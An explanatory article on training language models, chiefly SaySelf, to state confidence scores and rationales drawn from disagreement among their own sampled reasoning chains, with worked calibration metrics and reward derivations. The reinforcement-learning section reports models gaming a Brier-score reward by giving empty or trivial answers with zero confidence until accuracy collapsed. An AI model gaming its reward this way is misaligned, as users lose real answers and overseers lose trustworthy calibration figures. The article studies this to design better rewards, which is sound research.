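# Training language models to reflect on differences among their own sampled reasoning chains

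## What is a model being asked to reflect on?

Training language models to reflect on differences among their own sampled reasoning chains teaches them to state, in words and as a number, how sure they are of an answer. A model asked the same question many times often reasons its way to different answers. Researchers collect these attempts, have a language model summarize where they disagree, and train the original model to write such a summary, with a confidence score, in a single response. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model access to its own uncertainty. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) proposed a metric called SelfReflect for testing such summaries, and found that even models built for reasoning struggle to describe the range of answers they would give.

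### Sampling and the answer distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can diverge. A setting called temperature controls how much they tend to diverge. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5.

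Divergence matters most when the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This text is the reasoning chain, and since every token depends on the ones before it, one different step early on can lead to a different conclusion. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Asked for the distance between the stops, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 under greedy decoding and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other first worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

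Suppose someone asks a model for the birthplace of a certain film's director and samples ten responses. Six end in Vienna, three in Budapest and one in Prague. The frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 estimate the model's answer distribution for this question, meaning the answers it gives under repeated sampling and how often it gives each. With only ten responses, the estimate is rough. If the true rate for Vienna is 0.6, about 10% of ten-response sets will contain fewer than four Viennas or more than eight. The distribution also depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, Kirchhof and colleagues at 1, and a model that splits 6–3–1 at one temperature may split 9–1 at a lower one.

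Wang and colleagues used the samples to choose an answer. Their method, self-consistency, looks only at each chain's final answer and picks the most common one, here Vienna. With 40 samples per question, it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the chain, adjusted for length, made almost no difference because those probabilities were all similar. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the chosen answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested using it as a measure of uncertainty.

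That share is 0.6 for Vienna, but there are other ways to turn the ten answers into one number. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares three. Plain agreement gives 0.6. The gap between the most common answer and the runner-up gives 0.3. A measure based on entropy, which accounts for how evenly the answers spread over all the alternatives, gives about 0.18. Each figure falls as the samples scatter, but the three are not interchangeable as probabilities that Vienna is right. Like self-consistency, all three measures use only the final answers and ignore the rest of each chain, which the reflective methods set out to use.

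### Calibration and faithfulness

A model's 60 percent confidence that the director was born in Vienna can be reliable in two senses. It is calibrated if 60 percent of all the answers the model gives with that confidence are correct. It is faithful, in the sense used here, if it matches the share of the model's own sampled answers that agree. Six of the ten samples gave Vienna, so 60 percent is faithful even if the director was born elsewhere.

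Calibration needs an answer key and a large number of questions, since a single answer is simply right or wrong. Faithfulness needs no key and applies to each question separately. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave it a definition. They drew 20 further answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the original answer as the model's confidence. A second language model then scored the wording of the answer for decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to the claim going by the wording alone. For a response with one claim, the faithfulness score is

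faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

A flat "Vienna", with decisiveness 1 and confidence 0.6, scores 0.6. At the same confidence, "Probably Vienna" scores 0.9 if readers take it to mean 70 percent. The score penalizes too much hedging and too little hedging equally.

A model can meet one of these two aims without the other. If all ten samples say Vienna when the right answer is Graz, a model that says it is certain is perfectly faithful to its samples, but it is badly calibrated if this happens on many questions. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge will remove them. Conversely, a model that is right on 60 percent of questions and gives every answer 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but not faithful, because the figure is too low where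 all ten samples agree and too high where they split five ways. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

Which aim deserves priority depends on what one thinks a model can learn. The 2026 position paper argues for faithfulness as a feasible aim, since a model's uncertainty is a fact about the model, whereas spotting a confident error takes knowledge the model may lack. But the user asked about the director, so a faithful report helps only to the extent that disagreement among samples correlates with error. It gives no warning when all the samples agree on a wrong answer.

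Ordinary training achieves neither aim on its own. In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. They used a version of their score that weights every level of confidence equally and gives 0.5 to a model that never hedges. With a standard prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they answered decisively even when their samples conflicted. Prompts that asked for hedging raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges still corresponded only weakly to the variation among samples.

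Papers use "faithful" in different senses. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the sense described above. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to measure how little the true outcome surprises someone who accepted the stated confidence, so it again depends on correctness.

### Measuring calibration: ECE and AUROC

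The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model answers ten different questions. It is 90 percent confident in five answers, of which three are correct, and 50 percent confident in the other five, of which two are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.2. The result depends on the bin boundaries, so Lyu and colleagues preferred the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).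 Lin and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of answers.

Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Five of the ten answers above are correct and five are wrong, so there are 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4. The AUROC is therefore (9 + 12/2) / 25 = 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

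Relabeling the 90s as 60 and the 50s as 40 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.6, because the order of the answers has not changed. According to *Truth in Contrast* (2026), users need calibration to read the figure as a probability and discrimination to filter out doubtful answers. When discrimination is weak, filtering can discard many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 was wrong on 25 percent of questions. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent by declining the doubtful ones, it had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers.

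The formula that Xu and colleagues call ECE in SaySelf has no bins, which affects how to read their results. It averages the distance between confidence and outcome over individual answers. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence has a binned ECE of 0, but its unbinned figure is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the same model always reports 100 percent, the unbinned figure improves to 0.40.

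### Obtaining stated confidence before SaySelf

The simplest approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and needs only one response, but the numbers tend to be too high. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), reviewing methods that need no training, describes stated confidence as often overconfident and agreement among samples as the most reliable measure. Lyu and colleagues also found that sampling did better on nine reasoning datasets. GPT-4's stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.181, while the three measures drawn from 40 samples scored between 0.114 and 0.119 (lower is better). There is some evidence that stated confidence is less reliable when the model is asked for it together with the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the direction in a model's internal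 activations that tracks accuracy with the one that tracks stated confidence. The two were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of +0.26, but the similarity fell to −0.63 when the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response.

Training can improve the confidence a model states in a single response, but it requires a target confidence for each question. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer many kinds of arithmetic problems, computed its accuracy on each kind, and finetuned it to state that accuracy as its confidence on every problem of that kind. They acknowledged that an easy problem like 10 × 10 gets a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. After training on addition and subtraction, the model had a mean squared error of 22.0 percent on problems with several correct answers, well below the 34.1 percent for a constant guess. On multiplication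 and division, it did only about as well as the constant guess, with an error of 15.5 percent against 15.3 percent.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) labels each question separately by comparing one answer from the model with the answer key. It then trains the model on the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. The paper names this two-valued confidence as a limitation. A variant ignores the key when sorting the questions. It samples ten answers to each question and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure, so the label depends on how much the model's answers vary rather than whether they are correct. The variant ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than the original in all six comparisons on the ParaRel dataset, but in only two of six on MMLU.

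In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) trained a model to state its confidence as a percentage instead of one of two values. They sampled ten answers per question and computed the share that was correct, which they call expected accuracy. If nine were correct, the model learned to begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm about 90% confident". If none were, it learned to decline. Expected accuracy differs from agreement among the answers, since ten identical wrong answers have an agreement of 1 and an expected accuracy of 0. With this training, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model declined 61 percent of the questions it could not answer, against 34 percent with prompting alone. Yang and colleagues considered it outside the scope of their work to test whether the percentages were calibrated.

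The example of the director shows how far the labels differ. The table assumes that the model's single answer in R-Tuning was Vienna.

| Source of the label | If Vienna is correct | If Budapest is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions (Lin and colleagues) | same figure for the whole group | same figure for the whole group |
| One answer checked against the key (Zhang and colleagues) | sure | unsure |
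| Entropy of ten answers (variant by Zhang and colleagues) | depends on rank among all questions | unchanged |
| Share of ten answers that are correct (Yang and colleagues) | 60% | 30% |
| Agreement with the most frequent answer | 60% | 60% |

### What a written account was meant to add

Xu and colleagues objected that earlier methods were poorly calibrated, too coarse, or too slow because they required repeated sampling for every question. The criticism about coarseness applies more to R-Tuning than to the work of Yang and colleagues, who already gave individual questions their own percentages. SaySelf's main addition was the self-reflective rationale, a short first-person text in which the model explains what it is unsure of.

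The argument for such a text is that the same number can describe very different situations. Ten chains might all name the same director and disagree only about the birthplace, or six might name one director and four another, with each birthplace correct for the person named. Agreement is 0.6 both times, but the user should check a biography in the first case and the film's credits in the second. Xu and colleagues hoped that rationales would help users check a response and guide the model's next step, such as calling an external tool or asking for clarification. Kirchhof and colleagues make a similar argument using a question about the main city of France. "Paris, 75%" omits that the remaining samples named Toulouse and Marseille, which a sentence could include.

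A sentence can also be wrong in more ways than a percentage, which can only be too high or too low. In the French example, a summary that mentions only Paris omits alternatives that the model produced, and one that adds Orléans as a former capital includes something that appeared in none of the samples, even if a historian would accept it.

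## How are differences between reasoning chains turned into training data?

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts, so teaching it to describe differences among its reasoning chains requires examples of such descriptions. Each example needs a question, an answer, a rationale and a confidence score. In SaySelf, Xu and colleagues built the examples from the model's own attempts at questions with known answers.

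The paper illustrates the procedure with invented counts for a question about the younger son of the current US president. Of 100 responses, 80 name Joe Biden as president and Robert Hunter Biden as the son, while 20 name Donald Trump and his son. Biden was president at the time, so one of those 80 responses becomes the answer the model learns to imitate. The training example then continues with a sentence expressing uncertainty about who is president, and a confidence score of 8 out of 10.

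### From 100 samples to one training example

Xu and colleagues took 90,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that typically require several facts to answer. Their main model, Mistral 7B, answered every question 100 times at a temperature of 1.2, writing out its reasoning each time.

The high temperature produces more disagreement to write about, but it also affects the confidence scores, which come from the same samples. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that the share of samples giving a particular answer reflects randomness in decoding, whereas a belief concerns which answer is true. SaySelf's labels therefore express what the model believes only if that share matches the model's belief at a temperature of 1.2.

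Many of the 100 responses have nearly the same meaning, so Xu and colleagues grouped them. They used Instructor, a model that turns texts into vectors (embeddings) so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. They clustered one response with all others whose similarity to it was at least 0.9, then repeated this with the remaining responses until none were left. Finally, they picked one response at random from each cluster.

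The clusters this kind of procedure produces can depend on which chain it starts from. Suppose chains X and Y have a similarity of 0.92, as do Y and Z, but X and Z have a similarity of only 0.85. Starting from Y puts all three in one cluster, while starting from X leaves Z on its own.

Xu and colleagues used two checks to support keeping one response per cluster. First, the average similarity within clusters was 0.94, but this is weak evidence because the threshold for joining a cluster was 0.9. Second, they read through three clusters, in which 58, 80 and 74 percent of the chains matched exactly and the rest differed mainly in wording and sentence structure. Three clusters is a small sample from a dataset with at least one for each of 90,000 questions. Both checks test whether responses in the same cluster belong together, so neither would detect two clusters that should be one.

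The next step compares the selected responses with HotpotQA's answer key. A response counts as correct if it contains the annotated answer. Xu and colleagues report that this simple test has high precision on factual questions, though it would pass a chain that mentions the right answer only to reject it. If no selected response is correct, the question drops out of the dataset. Otherwise, the correct response becomes the target, and the size of its cluster determines the confidence score:

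c = round(10 × S / N),

where S is the number of responses in the target's cluster and N is 100. A cluster of 80 gives 8. Xu and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 to 10, but the formula gives 0 for any cluster with fewer than five responses.

With 100 samples, chance has a modest effect on the score. If the true share is 40 percent, roughly three in ten sets of samples will give a score other than 4, nearly always 3 or 5. The choice of clusters can also change the score.

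### One answer in two clusters

SaySelf draws contrasting chains from the clusters for the rationale and derives confidence scores from the cluster sizes. Clustering whole chains makes sense for the rationale but causes problems for the scores. In the rationale, a disagreement about the film's director is worth reporting even when both chains end in the same city.

Suppose 40 of 100 samples reach answer A by one route, 20 reach A by another and 40 reach B, so agreement on A is 60 percent. If the similarity between the two routes to A is below the threshold, they form separate clusters, and the score for A is 4 or 2 depending on which chain becomes the target. Xu and colleagues write as if each question had one correct response, and they describe no rule for choosing among several.

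| What the clusters group | Cluster sizes | Score if A is correct | Score if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chains | 40, 20, 40 | 4 or 2 | 4 |
| Final answers | 60, 40 | 6 | 4 |

A chain-based score thus depends partly on how many ways there are to argue for an answer. The cycling problem from the previous section had two valid ways to reach 25 miles, and a model that used each half the time could get a score of 5 even if it always answered correctly. Clustering can also make the opposite error, because two chains that differ only in the name of a city may have very similar embeddings. If they are put in one cluster, the score counts both answers, and the random choice of a representative determines whether the whole cluster is labeled correct.

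Counting chains has some merit. If two chains reach the same answer from incompatible facts, at least one contains an error, and a user who reads the reasoning should be told. But readers will take the resulting number as confidence in the answer, and Xu and colleagues themselves evaluate it against whether the answer is correct.

Other researchers cluster chains by their final answers alone, as in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (2024). This is easy for numbers but harder for free text, where "Vienna" and "the Austrian capital" should count as one answer. Matta and colleagues had a language model judge which answers were equivalent, and excluded refusals and truncated responses before computing the shares.

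For open-ended medical questions, *Calibrated?* (2026) instructed GPT-5-mini to group answers that express the same core clinical idea, whatever their wording, level of detail or additional explanation. The researchers inspected 50 clusters by hand. They acknowledge that a set of answers can have several valid groupings, depending on the level of abstraction, so labels based on answer counts still involve some judgment. Counting answers would, however, give A the expected 6 in the example above. SaySelf could have used answer counts for the scores and kept the clusters of whole chains for the rationales.

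### The instructions for GPT-4

GPT-4, a larger model from OpenAI, writes the rationales. Its prompt contains the question and the selected responses, with the correct response under one heading and the incorrect ones under another. Each response is listed with a "confidence score", which is its cluster's share of the samples.

Xu and colleagues ask GPT-4 to identify inconsistencies that could explain why the model is uncertain, and to summarize them in one to three sentences. GPT-4 should write in the first person, as if it were the model that produced the responses, keep to knowledge and facts that this model has about the question, and include the percentages. If the incorrect responses are consistent with the correct one, it should return "N/A".

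Two further rules are marked with the word "importantly". GPT-4 must not reveal which responses are correct, because the finetuned model will have no answer key when it answers a user. GPT-4 also must not write "my responses" or "the responses", because the training text contains only one response, and referring to several would teach the model to describe samples it had not drawn.

Both rules suit the conditions under which the model will later write its rationales, but they also hide how the statements were produced. GPT-4 infers the uncertainty by comparing texts, yet the result reads as though the model had introspected. For example, a reader of "I am uncertain about who is the current president" cannot tell that the sentence was based on an 80 to 20 split.

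Even though the summary's wording hides which answer is correct, GPT-4 is given that information when it writes the summary, so it can still affect what GPT-4 calls a confusion and what it leaves out. The prompt does have to identify the response that the rationale will follow, but neutral headings such as "selected response" and "other responses" would have done this without revealing which answer is correct.

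### The "Sky High" example

The prompt contains one worked example, with the question "Sky High starred the actress who is married to which actor?" The correct response, which identifies the actress as Kelly Preston and her husband as John Travolta, accounts for 6 percent of the samples. Another 33 percent name Kristen Bell, married to Dax Shepard, and 17 percent name Kelly Clarkson, married to Brandon Blackstock.

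The model rationale begins with uncertainty about the actress. It then gives "a high probability that the actress is Kristen Bell, instead of Kelly Preston", mentions confusion between Bell's voice acting and her on-screen appearances, and ends with "some probability" for Clarkson. By the formula, the confidence score is round(0.6) = 1. A training example like this would have the model answer "John Travolta", explain that a different actress is more probable, and give its answer a confidence of 1.

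The low score is consistent with the text, and together they would give a user much more information than "John Travolta" alone. The user would learn that the doubt concerns the actress and not her marriage, which is the kind of guidance Xu and colleagues wanted from rationales. The user would also wonder why the model had not answered "Dax Shepard".

This happens because the answer comes from the key, while the rationale and the score come from samples that mostly disagree with the key. Self-consistency would have chosen Bell over Preston and Clarkson. Such conflicts are probably common in the dataset. When Xu and colleagues applied self-consistency to Mistral 7B, it got only 33 percent of HotpotQA's test questions right. Whenever the most frequent answer is wrong but a correct one appears among the samples, the target is an answer that the model gave less often than the wrong one.

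A score of 1 is faithful, in the previous section's sense, to the original model, which named Preston 6 percent of the time. But the same example also trains the model to name Preston. If that training works, the model will name Preston more often, and a score of 1 will be too low for the trained model.

The rationale is also a loose summary of the samples. *SelfReflect* (2025), a later version of the study by Kirchhof and colleagues, includes a prompt for grading summaries of many answers on consistency (how accurate the details are) and relevance (how well they capture the important information). The "Sky High" rationale has problems with both. Many readers would take "a high probability" to mean well over half, but Bell's share was a third. The three responses cover only 56 percent of the samples, and the rationale doesn't indicate what the other 44 percent contained.

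Its remark about voice acting has a different weakness, which is that it relies on the kind of hindsight the rules about correctness were meant to exclude. The response about Bell asserts that she voiced the main character. None of the three responses expresses doubt about whether her role was on screen, and a model that took the role as fact would have no confusion to report. Only someone who knows that Bell is the wrong answer would think to explain the error.

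The example departs from the instructions it accompanies. Its rationale has four sentences, although the instructions allow at most three, and it replaces the percentages with phrases. GPT-4 had to follow either the instructions or the example, and rationales modeled on the example would contain no exact figures apart from the separate confidence score.

### What an outside author contributes

Xu and colleagues contrast their rationales with explanations written by human annotators, which may not be faithful to a specific model. SaySelf starts from the model's own chains, so the alternatives in a rationale should be ones the model produced, which is an advantage over a generic list of doubts. However, GPT-4 compares the chains, diagnoses the uncertainty and writes the rationale.

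GPT-4 can write rationales that rely on information Mistral 7B lacks. For example, it may identify why two actresses are easy to confuse even though Mistral 7B has no information connecting them. The rule limits GPT-4 to information Mistral 7B has, but GPT-4 must infer what that is from only a few responses. A rationale can therefore give a true and sensible reason for doubt that had nothing to do with why the samples diverged.

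Xu and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that researchers disagree about whether a written reasoning chain represents the process that led a model to its answer. If it does not, even a careful comparison of the chains will attribute the model's uncertainty to the wrong facts. They respond that adding rationales improved calibration in their experiments. That would be a good reason to include rationales in training, but a rationale can improve the confidence estimate that follows it without giving the true cause of the uncertainty.

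Mistral 7B also has a harder task than GPT-4 did, because it must produce the same rationale from only the question and its own single answer, without seeing the conflicting responses GPT-4 was given. It might do this by drawing on internal information about the alternative answers, or by learning what kinds of doubt GPT-4 tends to express about films, marriages or presidents. The training text is the same in either case, so only tests on the finished model can distinguish between them.

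### The training objective

Each finished example consists of a question q, a correct response s with its reasoning, a rationale r and a confidence statement c′, such as "My confidence is 8". Finetuning adjusts the model's parameters Θ to maximize

Σ [log P(s | q; Θ) + log P(r | s, q; Θ) + log P(c′ | s, r, q; Θ)],

where the sum runs over all examples. The first term rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the correct response given the question. The second does the same for the rationale given the question and response, and the third for the confidence statement given everything before it. By the product rule of probability, the three terms add up to log P(s, r, c′ | q). The objective is therefore ordinary next-token training on one continuous text.

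In that text, the model writes its answer first, then the rationale, then the confidence statement. The rationale therefore cannot improve the answer, even if the model notices a strong alternative while writing it. The confidence statement can draw on the rationale, so a low score follows naturally when the model has mentioned a highly probable alternative. To allow comparisons, Xu, Wu and colleagues also published a version of the training file with confidence but no rationales, and another with neither.

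The objective does not treat confidence as a quantity. If the label is 9, assigning more probability to "9" increases the objective, and it makes no difference whether the rest goes to "8" or "1". Suppose the model cannot distinguish questions labeled 9 from questions labeled 3, and 55 percent of them are labeled 9. The objective is highest when the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "9" and 0.45 to "3". With greedy decoding, it will then write 9 for every question, although the average label is 6.3.

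The confidence score is also a small part of the text. If the response and rationale together take 100 tokens and the score takes one, nearly all the terms in the sum concern wording and facts. The model can therefore improve a great deal on the objective by learning to answer HotpotQA questions and imitate GPT-4's prose before it learns much about which score to give.

### What the selection leaves out

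Xu and colleagues dropped questions with no correct response to avoid training the model on incorrect answers. Because they drew 100 samples per question, this filter is fairly lenient and mostly removes questions the model almost never gets right. If the model gets a question right 1 percent of the time, it has a 63 percent chance of answering correctly at least once in 100 samples, compared with 10 percent in ten samples.

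A warning would also be most useful on these questions. Suppose the model never answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 60 right half the time. The remaining 60 have an average score of 5, but the model's accuracy across all 100 is 30 percent. A model that learned the average score and applied it everywhere would be overconfident by 20 percentage points. To avoid this, it would have to infer from questions with a few correct samples how confident to be on questions with none.

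*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a stricter filter on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and each question received a confidence label between 5 and 95 percent based on the number of correct answers, with no rationale. As preregistered, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most frequent answer was correct. The model had answered 963 of these correctly all ten times, so about 87 percent of the remaining questions had the same label, 95 percent confidence. Training on them reduced the AUROC on new questions from 0.554 to 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

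Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, including 729 that the model had never answered correctly, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with the same labels shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching labels to questions. However, the finetuned model almost always stated either 5 or 95 percent. This second experiment was also not part of the registered plan, and it used only one small model and a single training run.

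SaySelf's filter is less strict than the one that failed. Applied to Cacioli's questions, it would have removed the 729 with no correct sample and kept 1,271, 76 percent of them with the highest label. It keeps cases like "Sky High", where the correct answer is rare and the score is low. HotpotQA was also harder for Mistral 7B than the trivia questions were for Gemma, so SaySelf's scores are probably more varied. Cacioli's result is a reason to check how scores are distributed after filtering, but it doesn't show that SaySelf's training must fail in the same way.

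The experiment also found that filtering out questions with a wrong most frequent answer made almost no difference to Gemma's accuracy. It fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent when Cacioli trained Gemma only on questions whose most frequent answer was correct, and to 49.7 percent when the other 893 were included. The added wrong answers plausibly did no further damage because Gemma would have given them anyway. If this holds for other models, SaySelf's filter removed its clearest examples of low confidence for little benefit.

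The filter has another effect, which would remain even if every question had a correct sample. Because the target answer is always correct, its share of the samples equals both the model's agreement with that answer and its expected accuracy on the question (leaving aside split clusters). The model therefore cannot learn from the training data which of the two to report after a wrong answer. For "Dax Shepard", agreement is 33 percent and expected accuracy on the question is 6 percent. No example in SaySelf's supervised data determines whether the score should be 3 or 1.

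The rationales have the same gap, because in every example the model's answer is right and the alternatives are wrong. The training data has no rationales that follow an incorrect answer, where the most helpful alternative to mention would be the correct one.

Cacioli suggests separating learning to answer from learning to state confidence. The model would be trained to reproduce the original model's greedy answer word for word, right or wrong, and add a calibrated confidence. This training would cover wrong answers without pushing the model toward new ones. Xu and colleagues observed that supervised finetuning tends to produce similar confidence scores for all answers, too low for correct ones and too high for incorrect ones. They added a reinforcement learning stage in which the model also attempts answers that turn out to be wrong and loses reward for being confident in them.

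## What does the reinforcement learning stage reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own responses, a formula assigns each one a number called the reward, and training makes the responses with high rewards more probable. During this stage of SaySelf, Mistral 7B answers questions from HotpotQA's training set, writing a reasoning chain, a rationale and a confidence score each time. Xu and colleagues define the reward as

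R = 1 − 2(I − c)²,

where I is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct answer earns 1 at full confidence and −1 at zero confidence, and a wrong answer earns the reverse. Because the formula squares the difference, the largest errors cost the most. Lowering the confidence in a wrong answer from 1 to 0.9 gains 0.38, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 gains only 0.06.

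### The best confidence to report

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected reward is

p[1 − 2(1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − 2c²) = 1 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it disappears when c = p. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model reports its true chance of being right, and it then equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). If Vienna has a 60 percent chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.52 for a confidence of 0.6 and 0.34 for a confidence of 0.9. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and SaySelf's version is a rescaled Brier score.

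Here p is the share of correct answers among all the cases that look alike to the model. The reward thus trains calibration, whereas the supervised labels came from the share of samples in a cluster. In the "Sky High" example, the supervised data left open whether the confidence after "Dax Shepard" should be 33 or 6 percent. Under the reward, zero confidence earns the most because that answer is always wrong, and this would be true even if all 100 samples had named Shepard. If a model learned this perfectly, its confidence would reflect its own samples less faithfully than before.

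Xu and colleagues used HotpotQA's training questions for both stages. If the same questions appeared in both, the model had already practiced some of the correct answers, so its accuracy during reinforcement learning was higher than it would be on new questions. Confidence that matches that accuracy would be too high for new questions.

### The linear reward

For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained a version with a simpler reward of c for a correct answer and −c for a wrong one. Its expected value is

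pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c,

which is a straight line in c, so the best report is always an extreme. A model should claim full confidence whenever p is above 0.5 and none whenever it is below. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would get the same score as one with a 95 percent chance.

The linear reward gave an AUROC of 0.514 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.716 for the quadratic reward and 0.652 for the model before reinforcement learning. On the five other test datasets, the linear reward gave AUROCs between 0.491 and 0.515, about the same as guessing.

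These results are worse than the algebra predicts. A model that reported 1 for its more likely answers and 0 for the rest would still partly separate right answers from wrong ones. The average linear reward equals accuracy minus the unbinned error that Xu and colleagues call ECE, so the published figures can be used to check how well the training worked. On HotpotQA's test questions, the average is −0.24 for the model trained on the linear reward and about zero for the model before reinforcement learning. On new questions, then, the training lowered the reward it was meant to raise. The model appears to have reported nearly full confidence almost everywhere, which would have given an unbinned error of 0.63, close to the actual 0.61. The derivation is a good reason to avoid a linear reward, but this experiment adds little further evidence.

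### When a wrong answer earns more

The quadratic reward has a different problem, which is that it can favor an answer that is certain to be wrong over one that is probably right. If the model reports its actual chance of being correct, p, which is the best confidence it can give, its expected reward is 1 − 2p(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0 and p = 1. "Vienna", with a 60 percent chance of being correct, gets an expected reward of 0.52, while "Unknown", which is certain to be wrong, gets 1 when reported with zero confidence. On hard questions, even an improvement in accuracy can lower the reward. If the model raises its chance of being right from 20 to 40 percent and reports both figures honestly, its expected reward falls from 0.68 to 0.52.

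SaySelf's results show no sign that the model exploited this. The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning. HotpotQA is the only one of the six datasets that Xu and colleagues also used for training.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.1% | 35.9% | 0.652 | 0.716 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.7% | 53.5% | 0.568 | 0.611 |
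| StrategyQA | 53.4% | 59.6% | 0.591 | 0.607 |
| FEVER | 55.2% | 53.9% | 0.580 | 0.648 |
| HaluEval | 85.3% | 84.3% | 0.593 | 0.732 |
| ParaRel | 62.0% | 63.2% | 0.600 | 0.682 |

AUROC rose and the unbinned error fell on all six datasets. Accuracy fell by about one point on three datasets and rose on the other three. The figures are averages of three runs, and Xu and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so the small drops may be noise.

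The same kind of reward has reduced accuracy to zero in other studies. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as the only reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that initially answered 63 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly when given paragraphs to read. Accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its calibration error was also zero, so calibration results need to be read alongside accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found the same collapse in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on all four of their datasets.

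SaySelf's reward is one plus twice the reward used in those experiments, so it ranks responses in the same order. SaySelf probably stayed accurate because of how Xu and colleagues trained the model. Training took only about an hour, and their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much each update can change the model. Supervised finetuning had also just taught the model to give full answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces, so a model that almost never writes "unknown" has little chance to learn how well that answer is rewarded. Longer training would give it more chances.

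### Adding a reward for correctness

Damani and colleagues removed the incentive to answer wrongly by paying for correct answers as well. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

R = I − (I − c)².

The expected reward is p² − (c − p)². Reporting c = p is still best and gives an expected reward of p², which rises with the chance of being right. "Vienna" now gets an average reward of 0.36, while "unknown" gets 0.

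The reward for correctness has to be large enough to make trying to answer worthwhile. If SaySelf's formula gave the initial 1 only to correct answers, the reward would be I − 2(I − c)², which Tan and colleagues call Brier-2. Its expected value at the best confidence is 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. When the model is more likely to be wrong than right, it would therefore do better to give up and earn zero.

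| Chance of being correct | SaySelf | Brier-2 | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

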